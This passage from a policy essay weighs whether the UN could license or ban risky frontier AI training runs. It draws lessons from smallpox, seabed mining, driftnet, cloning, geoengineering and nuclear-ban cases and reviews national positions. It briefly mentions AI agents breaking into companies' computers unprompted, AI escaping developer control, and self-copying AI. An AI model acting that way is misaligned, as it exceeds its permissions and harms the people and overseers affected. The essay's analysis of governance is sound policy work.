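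The research has brought some benefits, including tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, which American regulators approved in July 2018. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most of WHO's advisers thought scientists still needed the live virus to develop a second drug, but saw no need for it in vaccine research beyond the studies they had already approved.

In January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Senator Kaine's office warned in a letter that leaving raised biosafety risks, since WHO sets the standards for both laboratories. Three months later WHO inspectors visited Atlanta as usual and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). WHO's supervision has therefore continued for at least one inspection since the withdrawal, though the United States could refuse the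 next one.

Smallpox research is a much easier risk to permit than the Californian company's 3 percent run. It aims to protect the same people the virus endangers. Governments also have an estimated 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine. WHO's advisers thought that might be enough, because health workers would mainly vaccinate people around each case. Nobody has a comparable remedy for an AI system that has escaped its developers' control.

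### A licensing body for the deep seabed

The UN convention on the law of the sea, in force since 1994, comes closer than almost any other treaty to letting an international body act for everyone. It gives all rights to deep-seabed minerals to "mankind as a whole" and creates the International Seabed Authority to act on mankind's behalf. This seabed lies outside any country's jurisdiction and makes up about 54 percent of the world's ocean area, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). Under the convention, nobody may mine there without a contract from the Authority.

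The Authority's voting rules make permission easy to get. A commission of experts first reviews each application. If it recommends approval, the 36-member Council can reject the application only with a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each of four groups of states. One group has four members, drawn from the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, so two of them could save an application that the other 34 Council members wanted to reject. The application also succeeds if the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days. Rich countries secured these rules in 1994 as a condition for joining. Under such rules, a body that formally acts for mankind can let a few interested states push a permission through.

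So far the Authority has permitted only exploration. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity. Governments have worked for years on rules for commercial mining, but their annual meeting in July 2026 again ended without agreement. More than 45 states now want a moratorium until scientists understand the damage mining would do to deep-sea life, according to the environmental group WWF, cited in dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). Those states make up only about a quarter of the Authority's 172 members.

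The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. In January 2026 the government merged the reviews for exploration and commercial mining into one (S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026)). The leading applicant is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. It expects an American decision on its licence and permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Conservation groups have sued over the government's handling of the application, arguing that officials withheld documents the American law requires them to publish (Center for Biological Diversity's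 *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

Lawyers disagree about whether international law allows the United States to issue such a permit. American officials treat seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, which applies the *Lotus* principle to the ocean floor. Critics reply that the seabed's status as a common heritage has become customary law, and that the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration of that status in 1970. But the United States has objected to the convention's mining system since the early 1980s, which strengthens its claim to be exempt from any custom of this kind. Members of the convention must not recognise rights to minerals mined outside the system, so the company might still struggle to sell its nodules in many countries.

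Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts with the Authority and have sued it over an inquiry into whether they broke their terms. On 18 July 2026 an international tribunal found that they had a plausible right to know the case against them and ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the case the first judicial examination of the limits on the Authority's discretion. The company can therefore defend its existing contracts before the tribunal while its American affiliate seeks a permit that bypasses the Authority. A UN licensing body for AI would face the same tactic if any country with frontier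 companies stayed out.

### The driftnets that mostly disappeared

In the 1980s several hundred boats, mainly from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, fished the open ocean with nets up to about 50 kilometres long. The nets caught squid and tuna but also drowned dolphins, turtles and seabirds. In December 1991 the General Assembly called, without a vote, for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992.

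This was only a recommendation, but the big fleets stopped more or less on time, in large part because of American pressure. The United States threatened trade sanctions, and Japan gave in a month before the Assembly acted. In 1992 Congress passed a law that closed American ports to driftnet boats and let the president ban fish imports from countries that kept using the nets. Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN, stopped as well. Some cheating continued, and Italian boats went on using long driftnets illegally in the Mediterranean for years.

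The Assembly's text was still useful because it set the same deadline for every country, which made it harder for Japan to complain that it alone had to stop. It also gave American sanctions a justification beyond American interests.

### Cloning and geoengineering

France and Germany proposed a treaty in 2001 to ban reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Almost every government agreed that this should be illegal. But the United States, Costa Rica and many others also wanted the treaty to ban cloning human embryos for medical research, while Britain, China and others did not. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

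Governments eventually gave up on a cloning treaty, and in March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A country that allows research cloning can say that its research is compatible with both. Britain voted against the declaration and said its research would continue, and two months later scientists in Newcastle announced that they had cloned a human embryo. The United States, which had pushed for a ban on all human cloning, still has no federal law against cloning a baby.

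No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, but the declaration probably deserves little credit. Many countries had their own bans, and cloning in animals often produces failed pregnancies and sick offspring, so few doctors wanted to try it. The broad coalition may even have done some harm by insisting on a ban its opponents would never accept, which lost the chance of a binding treaty on the point where nearly everyone agreed.

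Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention decided by consensus that no geoengineering that might harm biodiversity should take place "until there is an adequate scientific basis" for it. They made an exception for small, controlled experiments. The decision only invites governments to consider this as guidance, although people often call it a moratorium. The United States isn't a member of the convention.

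Nobody has carried out geoengineering on a scale that would change the world's climate. Again, this is little evidence of the decision's effect, since no government was about to start. Some companies did go ahead with small projects. In 2012 a private company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compound into the Pacific off Canada, hoping to feed plankton that would absorb carbon dioxide. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a national ban. The 2010 decision did not stop either company, though a government that wanted a ban could cite it when writing its own law.

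### A binding ban without the nuclear powers

In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to convene a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the conference. In July 2017 it adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and 1 abstention.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since January 2021 and forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It binds more than 70 states, nearly all of which had already promised in an earlier treaty not to acquire such weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2017 that they "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". The nuclear-armed states still have about 12,000 warheads and are modernising their arsenals.

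Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons say it was always meant to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for landmines and cluster bombs. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. That may matter in the long run, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

### The six cases side by side

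| Case | Who decided, and how | Legal force | Who was bound | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus: permission from 1999 | World Health Assembly, usually by consensus | Weak, with WHO control over research as a condition | In practice, the United States and Russia | They kept the virus but accepted inspections |
| Seabed minerals: permission since 1994 | Seabed Authority, under rules that favour approval | Binding contracts under a treaty | Members of the convention and their contractors | No commercial mining yet, but the United States may permit it alone |
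| Driftnets: moratorium of 1991 | General Assembly, without a vote | Recommendation | Nobody, until national laws followed | Yes, the large fleets stopped |
| Human cloning: declaration of 2005 | General Assembly, 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions | Recommendation | Nobody | Research continued, and few wanted to clone babies anyway |
| Geoengineering: decision of 2010 | Members of the biodiversity convention, by consensus | Invitation to governments | Nobody | Unclear, since no government was about to start |
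| Nuclear weapons: treaty of 2017 | UN conference, 122 to 1 with 1 abstention | Binding treaty | More than 70 states, none with nuclear weapons | Not among the states with nuclear weapons |

Whether a measure is legally binding does not reliably predict whether it works. The driftnet recommendation largely ended the practice without being binding, because the main driftnet countries had agreed to stop. The nuclear treaty is fully binding, but the states it targets have not agreed to it and ignore it. The driftnet countries agreed partly under threat, which suggests that a ban doesn't have to wait until every country supports it voluntarily.

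Japan's case offers limited encouragement for AI. Japan gave in because it sold a great deal to the United States, and no country has similar leverage over both the United States and China. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some leverage through the chip supply, but they depend on American protection. The most plausible pressure would come from the two powers themselves, if each made its restraint conditional on the other's.

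### Permission needs a body with the right job

Governments gave specialised bodies, each under its own treaty, the power to permit smallpox research and seabed mining. The World Health Assembly was already running the eradication programme when it considered what to do with the last smallpox samples, and governments created the International Seabed Authority specifically to issue contracts. Neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council has a comparable mandate to license AI or the technical staff to do it. Two cases can't prove that a specialised body is necessary, but they suggest that one needs expert advisers, conditions it can check, and someone with the power to refuse permission.

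The smallpox case is weak on the last point, because the Assembly could hardly have refused. A UN body would be in the same position if it licensed the Californian company's run after the American government had already decided to allow it. It might still win access for inspectors in exchange for its approval, as WHO did. But people would take that approval as a judgment that the risk was acceptable, even if the body had given it mainly to get the access.

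The seabed case has a different limit. Nobody owned the minerals of the deep seabed, so governments could sensibly give mankind the rights to them and appoint a trustee. But someone in Dhaka already has her own claim not to be killed, and a treaty can't transfer that claim to mankind and then let an authority trade it for a share of the profits.

### Few actors, hidden copies and large benefits

As with smallpox, only a few actors have to comply with rules on frontier AI. An agreement among so few is much easier to reach than one covering hundreds of fishing boats.

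That advantage may not last. Scientists reported in 2018 that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA, and WHO has acknowledged that people could create smallpox using public information and common laboratory methods. Guarding the two official stocks offers much less protection if people can make the virus elsewhere. WHO responded by prohibiting attempts to make live virus from DNA and barring other laboratories from holding more than 20 percent of the smallpox genome, but it relies on governments to put these rules into national law. Monitoring a few large data centres would likewise become less useful if dangerous models came to need much less computing power.

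Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for driftnets. Inspectors in an aircraft can see a boat laying a 50-kilometre net, but they can't see what the chips in a data centre are computing. Smallpox has also been hard to track. In 2014 someone found 16 old vials in an American facility that was not supposed to have any smallpox, and six contained live virus. If a wealthy government could lose track of physical samples for decades, it could also miss a copied file of model weights.

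The largest difference is in how much people would have to give up. Governments could ban driftnets because squid boats had other ways to fish, and few people expected to profit from cloning babies. Nuclear weapons are the better comparison for frontier AI, since governments see both as vital to their power. AI also promises medicines and wealth, which makes restraint still harder to accept. A narrow ban could require less sacrifice. If the Californian company could get most of the medical benefit from a smaller and safer model, it would have an alternative to the 3 percent run, much as the squid boats had alternatives to driftnets. A ban on all advanced AI development would require much more, and the history of the nuclear treaty suggests that the leading countries would resist it.

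## Who wants the UN to decide, and who refuses

Neither the United States nor China has asked the UN to permit or ban the most dangerous training runs. The United States opposes any global regulator. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance but hasn't proposed that it limit anyone's training. Most other governments that want the UN involved want it to inform them or set standards. Calls for licences and bans come mainly from scientists and campaigners.

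### The American refusal

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Borenstein reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, explained the reasons to the Security Council the next day.

His main argument was about accountability, that American representatives "will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, so the United States wants the UN to provide information at most. The Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették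 a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026) reports a further argument, that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they don't yet fully understand.

There is a good case for refusing to let the UN decide. Nobody can vote out the Security Council if it regulates badly, as American voters can with their own government. A UN regulator would also answer partly to autocrats. Separate national rules let countries learn from each other's mistakes, while one bad global rule would hold every country back at once.

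The argument works for most uses of AI, such as medical software or hiring tools, but it fails for the Californian company's run, which has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Bangladesh can't protect its people from that run by following Kratsios's advice. Its parliament could ban the run, but the company could carry on without breaking any law that binds it in California.

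If people understand frontier AI too poorly to regulate it, they also can't know that a training run is safe.

The national regulation that Kratsios prefers is also limited so far. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But in July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers.

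### What China wants from the UN, and what it leaves out

On 24 November 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to support the UN as the "main channel for global technology governance", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Two months earlier he called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. These are requests for shared information and standards.

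China's best argument, which Fu made to the Council, is that exclusive blocs help a few powers keep their technological lead at the expense of smaller countries (etnet, *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化*, 2026). He has a point, since American export controls determine who can buy the most advanced chips, and most of the countries affected had no say in them.

Many governments share this worry about access. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, told the Assembly in September that he didn't want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). People and organisations made more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building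 capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some evidence that the person in Dhaka might want different priorities for the UN than her government does, though the submissions aren't a survey of the public.

As reported in the press, neither of Fu's speeches proposed a licence, a limit on training runs or inspections of data centres. In November he defended every country's right to peaceful technology, warned against stretching national security too far, and opposed interference in other states' internal affairs. China could cite any of these principles to refuse a UN inspection of its data centres.

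China is also creating its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and plans to host in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. It is meant for cooperation on innovation, and there is no sign that it would restrain anyone.

### The Bridgetown call and the next Secretary-General

At the close of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). According to UN News, it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to do this themselves. According to WAM (2026), he wanted comparable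 assessments and common terminology rather than a single approach for every country, so that a regulator in Barbados could understand a test from California.

Guterres asked for standards. The best case for starting with standards is that governments can agree on how to measure a risk while still disagreeing about its size, and any later limit would need those measurements. He also said that AI models must not evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety. Taken literally, this would rule out the 3 percent run, but the proposed framework has no means of stopping a company that goes too fast.

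It isn't clear how much governments will do. According to UN News, Guterres asked them only to "begin discussions", which could last for years. The summit's Call to Action mainly urged more investment in AI capacity in the global South.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. He plans to advise his successor to make sure that AI is properly regulated, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of that successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. The Security Council hadn't made that choice by the end of November, so nobody knows what the next Secretary-General will want from the UN on AI.

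In the Security Council's tenth straw poll for secretary-general, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two permanent members opposed her (Global Times' *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026)). Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency and so knows inspections well, had seven members in favour and three permanent members against, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. The American ambassador has raised the possibility of a caretaker, who would probably struggle to push through a framework that the United States dislikes.

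### The countries that want a new institution

The joint statement of September 2026 went further than Guterres did. Reports differ on whether 20, 21 or 22 countries signed it. The signatories include Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, South Africa, Singapore and the European Commission. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want mandatory testing before a company releases a model, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risk.

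They also want UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). This institution could still only call a meeting, so if the Californian company's model crossed a threshold, the company could keep training while states met.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India didn't sign. The Netherlands did, and ASML's chip-making machines give it more leverage than its size suggests. Britain and France aren't hostile to common rules. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, says he wants a single set of global principles and standards, but he plans to pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. That would include the American and Chinese governments but leave out most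 of the people at risk.

### What the company heads and Bengio asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Council for more than their own government wanted. Amodei asked for common standards and one narrow ban, on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman said rival countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology" and should do so again (Arab News). Neither seems to have asked for a body that could refuse his company permission to train a model.

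The strongest argument for their position is that common standards would let a careful company slow down without losing its lead to a careless one. Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that companies don't need to wait for such standards. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc. I think he is right that each company is responsible for its own choice. But a company that stops alone removes only its own share of the danger, so Altman and Amodei still have a reason to want rules that cover everyone.

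Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI as they do nuclear power (Stanciuc 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). This would reverse the default rule by requiring developers to show that a system was safe before going ahead. Developers have most of the evidence, so it seems fair to put the burden on them. They also admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", as Bengio put it in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. A regulator applying any serious version of this test would surely refuse the 3 percent run.

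The nuclear comparison implies a smaller role for the UN than it might seem to, because national regulators license reactors. If AI licensing worked the same way, the US government would license the Californian company, and the person in Dhaka would have no more say than she has now.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, explicitly addresses his demands to countries. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls for every country to require a licence both before developers build a system and before they release it. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and wants countries to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

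### The red lines due by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 banning certain uses of AI and certain actions by AI systems, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

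Governments can outlaw a few acts that hardly anyone defends, such as releasing an AI system designed to copy itself onto other people's computers, without agreeing on the probability of extinction. A short list of bans would also leave most useful research alone, which should make it easier to accept than a halt to all large training runs.

This approach has trouble with the 3 percent run. The company wants to build a useful product, not do anything forbidden, but the product might get out of control. To catch the run, a red line would have to specify a level of risk or capability, and governments would be back to arguing about how to measure it.

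With a month left, there is no sign of the agreement. The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue left red lines out of their summary, and even the countries behind the September statement proposed only to explore the idea of an institution. An agreement on a single narrow red line, such as one on biological weapons, remains possible in 2027, since Amodei has asked for one and resolution 1540 already covers much of that subject.

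### Why the UN's advisers stopped short of an agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 39 experts of the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It instead proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It left open the possibility of a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

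This order made sense in 2024. Experts disagreed widely about the size of the risks, and governments had not agreed on a rule for an agency to enforce. The Assembly could also create a panel and a dialogue with one resolution, whereas an agency with powers over states needs a treaty. The atomic agency took more than three years to set up, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957, even though both superpowers came to support it.

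The Advisory Body's condition is now closer to being met. The most capable systems were already concentrated in two countries, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' computers without anyone telling them to. The institution described in the September statement would have the power to verify but not to enforce, both of which the advisers held back.

### What an atomic agency for AI could inspect

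The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's records. They also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can detect particles of enriched uranium that a country failed to declare.

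A similar agency for AI could do several useful things:

- count the advanced chips in a data centre and compare them with sales records
- check a company's records of how much computing each training run used
- see whether outside experts had tested a model, and read the results
- examine how well the company guards its model weights against thieves
- collect reports of serious incidents and warn other countries

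Secret AI training would be harder to detect than secret uranium enrichment. A hidden enrichment plant leaves dust that inspectors can find years later, but once a training run ends and the chips are used for other work, there may be no trace outside the company's own records. Inspectors would depend heavily on those records, and on staff willing to tell them when a record is false.

The IAEA can't authorize dangerous activities on the world's behalf either. It doesn't license reactors, and its safety standards bind only governments that accept them, for instance in return for the agency's help. Its inspectors check whether countries are keeping promises they have already made. A similar agency for AI could publish a finding that the Californian company had followed every standard and the risk was still 3 percent, but it would need a new treaty power to grant or refuse a licence.

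The IAEA can't stop anything by force. In 1993 its board reported North Korea to the Security Council for refusing inspections, but North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb 13 years later.

Applied to AI, the IAEA model could also let the leading countries avoid inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons must open all their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA, while the five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the five permanent members of the Council, choose which of theirs to open. If governments copied this rule for AI, inspectors could visit every data centre in Bangladesh, but the United States and China could keep them out of those in California and Shanghai. An AI agency would be useful only if it began by inspecting the leading countries.

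The IAEA gives poorer countries a reason to support it by helping them use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. This approach would be worth copying for AI. Many governments rank access to AI above safety, so an AI agency that offered computing power along with inspections would probably win more of their votes.

### Deciding outside the UN

Governments and companies can make agreements on AI without the UN. After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for discussing serious incidents. The same month, Trump and six American technology companies signed a White House accord. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).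 UN News reports that, according to President Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed his Paris Call for AI Security.

| Alternative | Whom it reaches | Who has a say | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks and incident channel | The two countries with about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known clusters | Two governments | Share warnings, and perhaps agree on limits later |
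| White House accord | Six American companies | The companies and the Trump administration | Add internal checks, with no legal force |
| Paris Call | Those who signed it | Those who signed it | State common principles |
| National licensing | Companies that operate or sell in the country | That country's government, and its voters if it has free elections | Permit or ban under national law |

Of these, only national licensing could stop the 3 percent run by law, and only if the United States adopted it. Other countries could also press the company by closing their markets to it. Macron argued at Bridgetown that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of market access. If the European Union did this, a company that relied on European sales would have a strong reason to comply even in California, much as Japan gave up driftnets to protect its trade with the United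 States. Bangladesh could make the same threat, but the company would lose little by ignoring it.

The best argument for bypassing the UN is that two governments could cover nearly all frontier development. If the United States and China each licensed their own companies and checked on one another, the other 191 UN members would not have to agree to anything. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such checks when they inspected each other's missile bases under a 1987 treaty, without a UN inspectorate.

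An agreement of this kind might well make people safer than anything the UN could pass. But the two countries have only about 22 percent of the world's population. If they agreed to accept a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the governments of almost four in five of the people at risk would have had no part in the decision.

US-China talks and a UN role are compatible in principle. China's foreign ministry says it values its talks with the United States and still wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*. The two powers could negotiate limits and let a UN body verify compliance and hear objections from everyone else. That would require the United States to accept a UN role beyond exchanging best practices, and Kratsios has ruled that out.
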